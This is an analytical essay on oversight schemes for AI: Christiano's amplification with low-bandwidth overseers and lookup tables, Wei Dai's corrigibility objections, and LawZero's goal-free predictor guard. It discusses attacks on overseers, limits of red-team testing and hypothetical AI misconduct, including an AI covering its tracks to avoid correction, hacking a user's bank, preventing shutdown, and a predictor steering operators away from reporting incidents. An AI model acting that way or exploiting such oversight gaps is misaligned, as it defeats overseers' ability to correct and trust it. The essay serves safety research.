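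Christiano expects testers to find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often when they look for them as when they pick questions at random. On that estimate, 2 million chosen questions are equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random ones, and a 50-fold gain is enough to reach 100 million. He concludes that it would be easy to test whether 100 million random questions contain an attack. A dedicated red team, a group whose job is to look for failures, could do this and mix its questions in with the ones that developers use to collect training data.

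He would be surprised if the search found an attack on a careful overseer, and if it did, he suspects that people could train her to resist it. He feels pretty safe relying on 10⁸ questions not containing an attack and pretty unsafe with numbers like 10³⁰, and he doesn't know where in between the attacks would start. These are his intuitions, not the results of a search. The most optimistic version of his estimate, with ten testers and a gain of 1,000, gives the following times:

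| Random questions to cover | Complexity | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 27 bits | 18 days |
| 10¹² | 40 bits | 500 years |
| 10²⁰ | 66 bits | 50 billion years |
| 10³⁰ | 100 bits | 5 × 10²⁰ years |

Hiring more testers would help with 10¹² cases, but no workforce could cover 10²⁰. If the safety argument relies on testing, splitting has to do more than make each question simpler than the last; it has to reduce every question to around 30 or 40 bits.

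The gain from choosing questions is probably the least certain number in the estimate. It assumes that testers know roughly where to look. Against an unforeseen kind of attack, their questions may be no better than random ones, so 2 million chosen questions would test no more than 2 million random ones. Random testing can also miss rare questions. A question with a probability of one in 100 million has a 37% chance of never coming up in 100 million draws. It takes about 460 million draws to reduce that chance to 1%.

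### From a finite set to a lookup table

A limit on complexity is also a limit on how many questions there are. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 100 million different questions can each have a probability of one in 100 million or higher. Saunders treats 10⁸ and 10³⁰ as sizes for the set of inputs that an overseer may see. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* he works out roughly how much material each size allows:

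| Kind of input | Set of about 10⁸ | Set of about 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, each in one of 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |

A message can contain more words if it is in typical English, because readers can partly predict each word from the ones before it. An arbitrary word from a list of 10,000 carries about 13 bits, while Saunders's figures imply less than 3 bits for a word of ordinary text. The question "Does anything in [page] qualify the figure [total]?" is short enough for the smaller set, but a persuasive paragraph of a hundred words is too long for either.

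Saunders then turns the overseer into a tool. If the overseer can only see inputs from a finite set, testers could show her every input in the set, record her responses in a table, and use the table in her place. If her responses vary, as a comment under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* points out, the testers can show her each input several times and record how often she gives each answer. The rest of the system would work as before. At 200,000 inputs per person per year, a table with 100 million entries would take about 500 person-years to fill in. Christiano has also described an overseer who responds only to the billion most common queries, and her table would take 5,000 person-years.

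The limit has to cover everything the overseer remembers when she replies. If she could remember ten messages, each from a set of 100 million, there would be 10⁸⁰ possible histories, too many for anyone to write a table with a response to each.

Saunders concludes that if someone doubts a lookup table could do a task, however many times the system consulted it, they should also doubt that a low-bandwidth human could. People may easily miss this because, when they picture a human overseer, they tend to credit the system with a person's common sense, even though the person can use hardly any of it on ten words of text.

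A table is a tool under both definitions from the first section. It doesn't carry anything out, and anyone who has it can predict every output without knowing H's aims, even though those aims may explain why she filled in the entries as she did.

Reducing the overseer to a table of fixed answers makes safety easier to check. Unlike a person, the table doesn't have random lapses, so if the checkers have found every bad entry, the billionth call is as safe as the first. But a bad entry they missed gives the same bad answer every time, in every copy. An attacker who gets hold of the table can also search it for such entries.

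The person who fills in the table could draw on months of other people's thinking for an answer that takes her 30 seconds. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Saunders pointed out that a low-bandwidth overseer has little time and information when she answers, but that nothing limits how much work people do beforehand. They could train her in AI safety for a long time, write an overseer's manual with a checklist for corrigible behaviour and a list of ways in which small questions can go wrong, and red-team her before she starts work. He thinks this preparation should be safe because it involves people in normal circumstances.

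Wei Dai asked why people would be needed in that case. If they follow instructions on tiny inputs and can't use their wider understanding, they are "human transistors", and developers might as well write a program. Christiano gave two reasons for using amplification anyway. He thought the more important one was that somebody may be able to write an algorithm that works but is far too slow, and amplification could turn it into something fast enough to compete. He accepted that this could work without a human.

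His other reason is that people can do things with small inputs that are hard to program. For example, an overseer who sees only the phrase "something you design for the present" could suggest that it refers to a thing, and that the speaker is addressing somebody who regularly designs that thing for use at the time. She doesn't need the rest of the text for this, but she loses any skill that depends on seeing a whole sentence, such as translating well.

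### A universal core

A small table can do a lot if a system uses it often enough. In column-by-column addition, each step takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 200 possible inputs, and one person could check all the answers in an afternoon. With pointers to the next column, the system can use the table to add numbers of any length, and no step requires anyone to look at an entire number.

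Christiano asks whether something like this exists for reasoning in general. He calls it a *universal core*, a small set of question-and-answer behaviours that, used often enough, yields arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning. If people can reason about anything given enough time and help, then some core must exist, since it could include every question a person could put into words in a lifetime, but that core would be far too big to check. Christiano thinks finding a small one would require a better understanding of intelligence than researchers have, and he hasn't shown that one exists.

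Even a universal core would lack knowledge. After enough rounds of splitting, the overseers might know no French and be able to suggest only looking in a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss as long as the system can learn to make good use of outside information, including advice from human experts. Outside information can contain attacks, which brings back some of the original danger, but he hopes to keep that problem separate from the system's training.

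In his replies under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano said he wants a core that, as developers amplify it, doesn't start to optimise in ways that take control away from the user. He also wants it to get better at modelling the user, noticing ambiguity, and deciding when to stop and ask. He doesn't expect it to be good at these things at the start or after a few rounds, and he thinks it will probably have to gather information from the world. People who check the table would therefore be checking mainly for caution, since most of the competence has to come later.

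Christiano suggested that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of reasoning, would add the most value by finding an explicit core. He thought the core would probably contain the methods people use to answer questions such as "What is the right decision theory?" rather than the answers themselves.

Saunders lists what people would have to do before they could use a low-bandwidth overseer. They would need to know how to split tasks into tiny pieces without losing too much ability or taking control away from the user. They would need a more precise definition of corrigibility to tell whether a particular way of splitting a task preserved it. And they would need to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to lay it out as steps for a collection of lookup tables. In his view, humans first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI learns from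 that rather than really learning to reason from humans. Saunders became more nervous about Christiano's approach once he understood that it depended on low-bandwidth overseers.

Christiano estimated that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it will use an explicit core that people understand, and an equal chance that it will use a messy core learned from humans. An explicit core would be much easier to verify, because the checkers could compare each response with the reason it was included in the table. With a messy core, they would have many responses copied from particular people and no clear idea why those responses were enough. The table would still be a tool, but the evidence for its safety would come mainly from testing.

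If people can't write a core, a more capable system might write one for them. A commenter on *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* suggested using high-bandwidth overseers to construct the core, or to act as the overseer in the low-bandwidth scheme. These overseers would need to stay uncorrupted only until the job was done. In the commenter's example, a tree of 10²⁰ overseers probably runs into an attack, but a tree of 10¹⁵ doesn't, and is big enough to produce a good core. The smaller tree would still have to be extremely reliable. Keeping the chance of any failure in 10¹⁵ calls down to 1% would require each call to have a failure chance of no more than about 1 in 10¹⁷.

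Another commenter worried that a corrupted tree could hide the input that corrupted it in the core, where it would corrupt the people checking the core. The checkers could protect themselves by reading one short entry at a time, as a low-bandwidth overseer would, but then none of them would see how the entries work together.

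## The objection that a reduced overseer is no longer aligned

An overseer who sees ten words at a time is hard to attack, but she can't use most of what she knows. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai argued that this includes much of her knowledge of how to be helpful. He was answering *Universality and security amplification*, where Christiano had accepted that a restricted overseer would be "impoverished" and would no longer translate as well as the person she replaced. Dai thought the same reasoning applied to corrigibility and might remove the reason for starting with a human.

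### What a translator knows

Dai's main example is translation. Later in the discussion he gave a test sentence, shortened here to "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still." Taken literally, it means that some of those children were restless and others perhaps weren't. A speaker could also use it loosely to mean that the undisciplined children were restless in general. If the target language has no phrase that allows both readings, the translator has to choose. A good translator does this without much thought, because she has read the rest of the page and knows how people talk about schoolchildren. An overseer who sees only "some of the [group]" will give the literal meaning and probably won't notice that there was a choice.

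Dai's argument goes roughly like this:

1. To split a request helpfully, an overseer has to understand what it means, know how to get it done, and keep the user in control.
2. Much of what people know about these things is tacit.
3. People can fully use this knowledge only on the kind of input they learned it from, which is whole sentences and whole requests in context.
4. A low-bandwidth overseer never sees such inputs.
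5. She therefore loses much of what made the person helpful, and a model that learns from her never acquires it.

Dai sees splitting a request into smaller tasks as a kind of translation. When he tries to be corrigible, he says, he builds a model of the user from everything he knows about her and about people in general, and uses it to interpret her request. Then he looks for an action that balances the request against her values and, above all, keeps her in control. He doesn't think he has conscious access to most of the information he uses, or to how he builds the model and weighs these considerations.

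The claim that much of this is tacit seems right. Christiano had suggested that people could justify calling a picture a cat by making simpler and simpler claims about it, down to the shade of single pixels. In a comment under *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Dai replied that this works only when people understand the difference between the categories. Most people can tell two similar-looking friends apart in photographs without being able to say how. A commenter on Dai's post gave a social example, a friend who brings slips of paper with clever replies to a date and reads from them. It is easy to tell him to stop but much harder to explain what is wrong in a way that would also prevent similar mistakes.

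The claim that tacit knowledge works only on whole inputs is too strong if taken literally. One reply in the thread points out that a person who sees a single word still understands it. She can even imagine sentences in which it would be ambiguous. But she doesn't know whether any of them is the sentence she is working on, so she has to give the same answer whichever sentence the word came from. She loses the knowledge that depends on how the pieces fit together. That is a large loss for translation, and probably for requests too, since the same words can be a joke from one user and an instruction from another.

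If Dai is right, the reduced overseer will interpret requests too literally and won't realise it. The second problem is more dangerous, because an overseer who knew that a request had two readings could ask the user which was meant.

Yudkowsky had a similar complaint about the scheme as a whole. In a March 2018 summary on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he wrote that Christiano's answers to some objections seemed to make other difficulties worse, and that he couldn't see any one consistent version in which everything worked. Dai's argument is a specific case of this, because smaller pieces help with security but take away the overseer's understanding.

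### Learning it again from outside

Christiano answered that the system could learn from outside sources what its overseers could no longer supply. A group that translates badly could consult bilingual texts or ask a human translator. Dai agreed that a sufficiently amplified group could learn about language, helpfulness and control this way, and then use what it had learned to split tasks better, but he had two objections.

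One objection is that amplification contributes little to this plan. If the individual overseers can only carry out literal-minded steps, developers could train an ordinary machine learning system on the same texts without using overseers.

The other is a dilemma about how much to show outside experts. Suppose the group asks an outside translator about the undisciplined children. If it shows her the whole page, she can use all her skill, but the page may contain an attack, in which case the group will learn from a corrupted source. If it shows her only three words, she is safe, but she is in the same position as the overseer who needed her help. The group faces the same choice when it asks people what "keeping the user in control" means.

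A reader asked Dai why the size of the pieces should decide whether the outside person gets corrupted. Christiano answered that there are many reasons to consider an input safe, and that his post relied on only one of them, simplicity. This makes the dilemma less severe for translation. A group could learn French from novels printed in 1950, whose authors can't have been trying to manipulate an AI, and a translator could read those novels whole. It helps less with learning about a particular user. The group needs to know what she wants now, and the evidence includes her current messages and whatever other people have been sending her, some of which an attacker can write.

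### "Human transistors"

Dai compared people who each see only tiny inputs to "human transistors" and asked why developers shouldn't just write a program. Christiano gave two reasons for using amplification even in that case. The more important one, in his view, is that amplification can speed up an algorithm that works but is far too slow.

The test sentence illustrates what he meant. The full sentence has 20 words, and there are about 1.8 billion ways to split it in two and keep splitting the parts until only single words remain. A group that tried them all would never finish. But once a distilled model has learned to give the meaning of short phrases in one step, the group can start from phrases instead of words, and the next model can learn longer phrases.

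Dai replied that many slow algorithms have shortcuts of their own. This one does, because a sentence of 20 words contains only 210 stretches of consecutive words, so a program can store the possible meanings of each stretch instead of working them out again for every way of cutting the sentence. Christiano answered that a general reasoning algorithm has to compete with deep reinforcement learning, in which a large neural network learns from rewards. He knew of no other method of approximation that could compete, and didn't expect the algorithm itself to suggest one. His reply seems fair, but it only helps if somebody has the algorithm. It also gives no reason to involve a human, as Christiano accepted.

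His other reason was that people can express much more than hand-written code can, even on small inputs. Saunders added that it is easier to give a person instructions in ordinary language than to write a formal algorithm, although the result is harder to verify. In his example, an overseer sees a word *w* between two pointers that stand for the rest of a sentence, and sends out one query for each possible meaning of *w*. Dai objected that a program with a dictionary could do this, and that dictionaries aren't expensive. Christiano answered that the overseer could do the same with grammatical phrases of up to ten words.

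By Saunders's estimate, there are about 100 million ten-word inputs of typical English, which is the size of table Christiano thought people could check. No dictionary covers these inputs, so a person does seem to contribute a sense of what a short phrase is likely to mean, which nobody has managed to write down. But Dai had asked a harder question: whether overseers on small inputs could model a user and reliably detect mistakes in the model. Christiano agreed that this was out of reach for a small core of reasoning. His second answer therefore shows that the overseer contributes more than a transistor would, but leaves open whether she contributes enough for alignment.

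Dai also asked how the scheme could keep up with other AI. Suppose H translates better than the best machine. Dai could see a group of low-bandwidth copies of H matching the machine only if each copy acted as one of the machine's artificial neurons and ignored everything H knows about language. Christiano expected a naive approach to work, in which the group turns the source text into a representation of its meaning and then puts that into the target language. He had tried thinking of hard tasks and splitting them, and found it very hard to get stuck.

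Dai pointed out that the models would then have to learn linguistics before they could learn translation. In 2018, machine learning systems could learn to translate but, as far as he knew, couldn't learn to apply linguistics well enough to reproduce that skill. Language models can now both translate and explain grammar, which weakens the example, although explaining grammar falls well short of translating by explicit rules.

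Christiano accepted the general restriction that the steps people split a task into can't be much harder to learn than the task itself. In another example from the thread, the task is to find some property of a molecule. A network might learn to predict it directly from measurements, whereas a group that knew the physics would run a quantum simulation, which is much harder to learn. Christiano answered that the group only has to find whatever structure lets the network predict the property, and that this will sometimes be an opaque rule that happens to work. People would then need a separate argument that the rule is safe.

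### What preparation can supply

Saunders thought Dai was underestimating the work that people could do before an overseer answers anything. He thought the question should be whether a community of AI researchers, with a long time to think, could train someone so that she and her assistants would spot the ambiguity in a request, rather than whether a person with 15 minutes would spot it. He considered this hard and uncertain, and wanted experiments. Dai wanted them too, but couldn't imagine any such training that didn't amount to "execute this hand-coded algorithm".

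The thread gives examples of instructions that the training might include. An overseer should replace the question "What behavior is best according to values {V}?" with one about what to do when {V} is only her best guess at what the user cares about. The second wording makes clear that the values are someone else's and that the guess may be wrong, so it can be worth checking with the user. She should also avoid asking for the fastest way to make the user some toast, and could instead ask for the fastest corrigible way, or for each method along with its pros and cons. If she reasons backwards from a goal to a step such as making sure that "this meddlesome human" can't stop her, she should recognise that the step is bad.

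Rules like these fit into small questions, which supports Saunders's argument. Part of what a person knows about corrigibility can remain as a habit of wording questions in a certain way.

But the way the rules came up supports Dai. Christiano's original example of a bad split had confused both Dai and Saunders. Dai had assumed that a representation of the user's values would include uncertainty about them, and he guessed that more than 80% of readers were confused too. Christiano replied that he didn't feel able to write the sentence well because he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible. He thought his clarification had probably been misunderstood as well. If two careful readers who had the whole post could misread one instruction, a manual for people who see ten words at a time will be very difficult to write.

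### Meaning well and doing well

Saunders suggested that people had been using "corrigible" for two properties. *Intent corrigibility* means that the system doesn't optimise for bad outcomes. *Consequence corrigibility* means that it is competent enough for its actions to have results that people would call corrigible, such as leaving the user in control. He thought IDA needs a guarantee of intent corrigibility even in the worst case. For consequence corrigibility, he thought the claim is only that IDA performs well on average, because no system with limited resources can foresee everything.

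He expected different designs to do well on different properties:

| Design | Intent corrigibility | Consequence corrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| IDA with overseers who see a lot | Could fail | Could be good, as part of general competence |
| IDA with overseers who see very little | Could hold | Could fail for lack of competence |
| Standard machine learning | Fails once the system optimises hard enough | Developers can train for it |

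Saunders didn't know whether any amount of information between the two kinds of overseer would give enough of both.

Dai tested the distinction with an example. He asks an AI to make him some money, and it hacks into his bank without leaving a trace, not knowing that this is against his morals. Christiano considered this a failure of competence rather than incorrigibility. He thought it was easy enough to avoid and not serious enough to ruin the overall plan. The AI would have been incorrigible if it had covered its tracks because it knew that Dai would otherwise correct it. Christiano thought people had a much better chance of preventing an AI from actively avoiding correction than of preventing every misunderstanding.

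Saunders classified the same case differently. He thought the AI had formed a rough model of Dai's morals and optimised for it too hard, which a system with good intent corrigibility should know not to do. His example of a pure failure to predict consequences involves a user who doesn't mind the hacking as long as he stays out of jail. The AI plans accordingly but underestimates the police, and the user goes to jail.

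Their disagreement matters for a reduced overseer. On Christiano's view, she could be corrigible without understanding people well, as long as she never acts to avoid correction. On Saunders's view, she also has to recognise when a model of someone's values is too rough to optimise, which is closer to the judgment that Dai thinks she has lost. Saunders still thought it somewhat likely that a system would understand its own knowledge of corrigibility before it became competent enough to cause bad outcomes intentionally. The exception was narrow skills that are dangerous on their own, which he said an overseer would have to avoid training first.

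Another commenter doubted that a group in the early rounds could recognise bad intent, because none of its members have the context and many deceptive actions are obvious only to someone who sees the whole. Saunders replied that an AI could come to favour punching a human in two ways. Many small errors in how it scores actions could add up, or it could give a high score to one feature, "this action prevents the human from turning me off". The group would only need to rule out the second, which should leave some trace, such as a simulation in which the AI discovered the advantage. The commenter wasn't persuaded but couldn't think of a good counterexample.

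### What each side conceded

Part of the dispute was about the meaning of "corrigible". Christiano's published list of corrigible behaviour included helping people make better decisions, clarify their preferences and keep control of their resources. Dai had reasonably taken this to require near-human ability to understand a user. Christiano explained that he meant helping people do these things as well as the AI can, with no minimum level of ability, so an AI that understands people poorly can be corrigible in this narrower sense.

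Dai then wrote that he had "seriously misunderstood" the term "corrigibility", and he added a note to the top of his post saying that he uses it differently from Christiano. He didn't withdraw the argument, but he said that if corrigibility didn't include modelling the user and noticing ambiguity, he had no strong intuition about whether people could find a small corrigible core without hard-coding it.

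Christiano called the post a reasonable response to his public writing, and a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification could work. When Dai asked him to complete the sentence "It actually means ___", he said he had no simple definition. In a comment on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), he wrote that nobody had pinned down a useful concept of corrigibility, and that there was no training regime he believed would ensure it. He also saw a significant risk that he would become very pessimistic about the "pure" version of his approach.

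They still disagreed about how dangerous a well-meaning but obtuse AI would be. Dai expected it either to refuse most requests or to make many more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano answered that understanding the user is only one of many things that make an assistant safe. He also thought that, by the time the AI reached human level, its skill at modelling people would depend mostly on the trained model's capacity and how it used that capacity, and much less on the early rounds.

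A commenter worried that such an AI wouldn't know when a decision was important enough to check with its user. Christiano thought simple arguments about irreversibility and the use of resources would cover most cases, since it doesn't take much wisdom to see that a permanently binding agreement is important. He felt his critics were imagining an AI that was very clever in some ways and implausibly dumb in others. Dai asked why that was implausible, since nobody had shown that people working on small inputs can reason about everything, and even if they can, some subjects may take many more rounds than others. Dai's reply is strong, because a group could be superhuman at mathematics, which splits easily into steps, long before it could tell that a user was being sarcastic.

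Dai returned to the subject in November 2025 with *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of problems he has tried to make clear to other people. It includes both corrigibility and IDA under problems with specific philosophical and alignment ideas. When a commenter asked whether anyone had made progress on his problems, Dai said that Christiano had acknowledged some of those he raised about IDA and had attempted solutions, "which I'm not convinced really work". He gave no new argument, so the comment shows only that he hadn't changed his mind.

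Other researchers have kept the goal of corrigibility without reducing the overseer. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes building foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models, whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. A model that learned from whole texts wouldn't have the gap in understanding that worried Dai, but its concept of control would be somewhere in its network, where nobody could check it entry by entry.

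### Can a lookup table be aligned?

Christiano defines alignment by what a system is trying to do, and a lookup table doesn't try to do anything. If a lookup table can replace the low-bandwidth overseer, it is unclear what it could mean to call her part of the system aligned.

One answer is that the table inherits the intent of H, the person who filled it in. This is partly right, since H's wish to help explains why the entries are as they are. But if a malicious person or a random process happened to produce a table with exactly the same entries, it would do the same thing in every case. H's good intentions are therefore evidence that the entries are good, but they have no further effect once the table exists. They were also intentions about single entries, and H may have meant well on every line without considering what a billion lookups in a row would do.

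Another answer is that only the whole system can be aligned. Christiano lends some support to this view. He told Dai that a giant organisation made of aligned agents can be unaligned, and that a long computation he carried out could be unaligned even if he was aligned himself. Presumably, a system whose parts have no aims could also behave as if it were trying to help.

The meaning of "trying" is still unclear for such a system. Christiano said he meant it *de dicto*, so an aligned AI aims at "whatever the user wants" under that description, and may be wrong about what that is. On the *de re* reading, it would have to aim at the particular things the user does want. The two readings differ when, for example, an AI runs simulations detailed enough to contain suffering minds because it hasn't realised that its user would object. Christiano called that a moral error by an aligned AI. An AI that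 secretly plots to kill everyone and hides this because it knows the user would object is unaligned.

Dai was unsure how large an error could get before it no longer made sense to say that the AI was trying to do what its user wanted. He proposed measuring the share of the greatest achievable value that the AI would produce with unlimited computing power. Christiano objected that this doesn't measure how the AI behaves with the computing power it has. He argued that the difficulties they had been discussing all come from imperfect models of people, so the definition would leave them out even though they would remain in practice. He offered no formal definition of his own. Neither Dai's measure nor Christiano's informal notion could apply to a table alone, because what a table achieves depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

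The simplest answer is that the word "aligned" no longer applies to an overseer reduced to a table. People can still check whether any entry contains a request for the best action under a guessed set of values, or passes along a step that would stop the user from intervening. Both are properties of the text, so neither check requires attributing a motive to the overseer.

This answer is compatible with the view that the whole system can be aligned, and together they describe the situation better than the idea of inherited intent does. However, the inductive argument for IDA started from the fact that H is trying to help. A table doesn't provide that starting point, so somebody would have to show that a system built from its entries behaves as if it were trying to help. Christiano told Dai that an aligned H doesn't guarantee an aligned AI, and that people would have to find out what other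 conditions H must meet. He could see two ways to repair the induction: requiring more than alignment from each overseer, or changing how amplification combines overseers.

### Who notices a wrong translation?

Dai asked how IDA recovers from a mistake by H. Suppose a customer sends back the sentence about the children with a note that the translator picked the wrong reading. A neural network can learn from this by adjusting each of its connections slightly, in proportion to its contribution to the error. But in IDA, H stays the same in every round, and no overseer in the tree saw the whole sentence.

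Saunders first suggested running several versions of a query, with different methods or random choices. This has the same weakness as the voting remedy, since if H misunderstands a word, so do all the copies. Using different people wouldn't help if the whole field of linguistics lacked a concept. Dai's example was implicature (what a speaker suggests without saying it), which the careless reading depends on. Saunders agreed that random variation wouldn't fix such an error, but thought the group might recover once told that the final answer was wrong.

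After detecting a mistranslation, the tree of overseers would have to find the step responsible. Saunders proposed designing the tree so that people could trace a wrong word back to the overseer who produced it. Dai replied that the choice between two readings might rest on two large subtrees, each estimating how likely one reading was, and that the error could be anywhere in either. A programmer debugging translation software can check whether each part's output makes sense as language. Overseers who see only fragments can't do that, because they gave up understanding the text as a whole.

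Saunders then sketched a procedure modelled on how neural networks learn. The group starts from the one answer it knows, the corrected translation, and asks of each subquestion how a different reply would have made the result more correct, then repeats this further down the tree. Each overseer needs to understand only her own step, so if the translation took a million steps, one round of correction would take roughly a million more. He admitted that it might take many rounds. An overseer's reply often can't be changed by tiny amounts, as a neural network can, and trying combinations of changes could take exponentially long.

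In his clearest example, a group acting in a room searches its store of background knowledge for anything about a vase, finds nothing, and breaks the vase. After a complaint, the group works out that the entry "vases are breakable" would have led to a better decision, and adds it. The next time, the group finds the entry and is careful. Saunders and Dai both thought the unsolved step was working out which missing fact would have changed the decision, because each member of the group understands only a fragment of it.

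Christiano didn't expect to fix errors this way. When something went wrong, he would add it to a record of experiences and rely on whatever mechanism makes decisions from that record. He wanted the system to make fewer errors than a reinforcement learning agent in the first place. Dai asked how it could do so without a concept such as implicature, unless it could invent concepts itself. He thought that ability came close to doing science in general. He added that no example of a hard task can count against the scheme if the answer is always that the system will invent the tools it needs.

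Christiano replied that a reinforcement learning agent succeeds without doing science, and that IDA should find and use whatever mechanism the agent uses. Sometimes this would be a rule that works for no visible reason. His example was a black box containing a small circuit of 20 random components, where at some point the only option is to guess and check. But he had already called searching for trees that perform well "scary business", because it brings back the usual problems of machine learning. He thought the system would need some trial and error, and that people should keep it to a minimum. Rules found this way would come from outside the checked table, and people would have to establish that they were safe without knowing why they worked.

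## Machine overseers built to predict rather than pursue goals

The overseers so far have been people, or tables that people filled in. A machine could perhaps read whole documents, as a high-bandwidth overseer does, and, like a table, have no aims for an attack to corrupt. The main advocate of this idea is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal, to build what he calls Scientist AI. It would be a tool in the sense that matters for oversight, because it would return estimates and do nothing to bring about an outcome. But nobody could list its responses in a table, so the case for trusting it has to rest on how developers train it.

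### Estimating the chance of harm

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divide Scientist AI into two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that would explain the available data, and an *inference machine* uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. They compare this division to Go, whose rules fit on a page of code. Playing well takes a large neural network, but the network can learn from as many practice games as the rules can generate. They hope that compact theories about the world could similarly generate training examples, including examples of dangerous situations that are rare in real data.

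The system keeps many theories at once and weights them by Bayes' rule:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

A theory that takes ten more bits to write down starts out about 1,000 times less probable, so it must fit the data better to end up equally probable. The system's answer is the average of the theories' predictions, weighted by probability.

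Suppose an AI agent runs a water company's pumps and proposes switching off East Hill station overnight to save electricity. Before the agent can act, a guard estimates the chance that some homes will lose their water supply. Under one theory, which the guard weights at 90%, the chance is 0.1%. Under another, weighted at 10%, the neighbouring station can't cope alone and the chance is 20%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. If the company's threshold is 1%, the guard blocks the action. A guard that used only the more likely theory would have estimated 0.1% and allowed it.

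This protection depends on the system having generated the theory about the neighbouring station. Bengio and his co-authors compare the search for theories to trying to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They would give the system all existing human theories to start with, so that it at least wouldn't miss a danger somebody had already described. They also require the guard to be at least as capable as the agent it guards, because a more capable agent could find plans whose dangers the guard can't detect.

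LawZero's researchers made the rule more precise a year later. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call the trained model the Predictor, and put ordinary code around it to decide what to release. The code compares the chance of a specified harm if it releases an answer, p₁, with the chance if it withholds the answer, p₀. It withholds the answer if the rise in log-odds,

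log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)),

is at least some threshold α. With natural logarithms and α set to 1, the rule works like this:

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | Release |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 3.06 | Withhold |
| 50% | 70% | 0.85 | Release |

The last row looks wrong. Log-odds are sensitive to small probabilities, which is useful for rare catastrophes, but a system already in trouble could make things much worse without reaching the threshold. Developers would then need a lower α, or a second limit on the absolute increase in probability. The rule also assumes that withholding is the cautious option. If the pumps need a decision during a flood, doing nothing may be more dangerous, and the paper leaves such cases for separate analysis.

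A single figure such as 2.1% also doesn't show how much the result depends on the weights. If reasonable people could give the theory about the neighbouring station a weight anywhere from 2% to 10%, the chance of harm is between 0.5% and 2.1%. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes judging an action by the upper end of such a range, and adds deferring as a third option alongside releasing and abstaining. The pump decision seems a good candidate for deferral because the 1% threshold falls inside the range.

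### Why it might stay without goals

The 2025 paper describes agency as having three parts: intelligence, *affordances* (the actions open to a system), and goal-directedness. It argues that a system needs all three to pose the dangers it warns of. The paper proposes keeping the intelligence, limiting the affordances to reporting probabilities, and trying to prevent goals from forming.

A predictor could come to pursue accuracy as a goal. If developers rewarded it for being right over the long run, it could do better by making the world easier to predict. A guard that forecasts pump failures might learn to give warnings that lead the operators to run every station the same way every day. LawZero therefore wants to train its Predictor on a fixed set of data and never to reward, rank or select a version of it for what happened after people used its answers. The 2026 paper calls this *consequence-invariance*.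 The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

LawZero's rule forbids a company with three versions of a guard from keeping the one with the fewest reported incidents, though this would be a natural choice. Choosing that way selects for anything that lowers the count, including both warning operators of real dangers and persuading them not to report incidents. Developers may add what happened to the data for a later training run, as ordinary observations, but they must choose between versions by how well each explains the fixed data.

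A predictor could also gain influence by choosing between answers that are equally correct. If a forecast that a bank will fail causes a run on the bank, both "it will fail" and "it won't" may come true once published. The 2025 paper suggests asking the Predictor about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. The 2026 paper treats the published answer as a value set from outside, so that the Predictor can estimate what would follow from each possible answer. The surrounding code then chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts, using written criteria that people can audit.

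One of its examples shows what the formal version of consequence-invariance rules out. A marker on a number line starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time, and the Predictor's published forecast affects which way it goes. Swapping left and right changes nothing that matters about this world, so an invariant Predictor has to treat the two sides as mirror images. If it were secretly steering the marker towards 5, it would have to push right at 3, so by symmetry it would have to push left at −3, away from 5. It therefore can't steer to 5 from everywhere, but it could steer to 0, which stays in the same place when left and right are swapped. The paper acknowledges this and says that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has and whether the system's language can express them.

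A partly trained Predictor will almost certainly fail this test because its errors will be lopsided, so LawZero requires only the training process to be invariant.

### Learning from people without copying them

A model that learns to continue human text may pick up human aims along with human knowledge. To prevent this, LawZero would turn each source into a statement about who said what. From a water company's report, for example, the Predictor would learn that the company claims the pumps used a fifth less electricity per litre, and would treat the truth of that claim as an unknown to estimate.

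A human overseer who reads the persuasive paragraph on page 214 may come to believe it. The Predictor treats the paragraph as evidence that somebody wrote it, and one explanation is that the company wants its figures to look good. It would likewise treat an instruction such as "ignore the footnote" as a record of what somebody wrote, and would have no special reason to obey it.

The Explainer component generates statements that might explain the evidence, such as "the 2024 total leaves out a station", and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. For every claim in the data, one of the Explainer's statements must be that the claim is true. People could read these statements and ask for more detail.

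This would preserve much of the understanding that Wei Dai thought a reduced overseer loses, because the Predictor could use a whole page to interpret a sentence. But the paper gives requirements for the step that labels sources, not a finished method, and an attacker who corrupted the labelling might get a false claim recorded as a measurement. The paper's guarantees also don't cover hostile questions. And the Predictor's network could contain knowledge that it never puts into words. Researchers call the task of getting a model to report what it knows *eliciting latent knowledge*, and LawZero claims only a partial solution.

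### The 2026 safety argument

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release about the paper, describes the chance of training a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions, and this claim depends mostly on those conditions.

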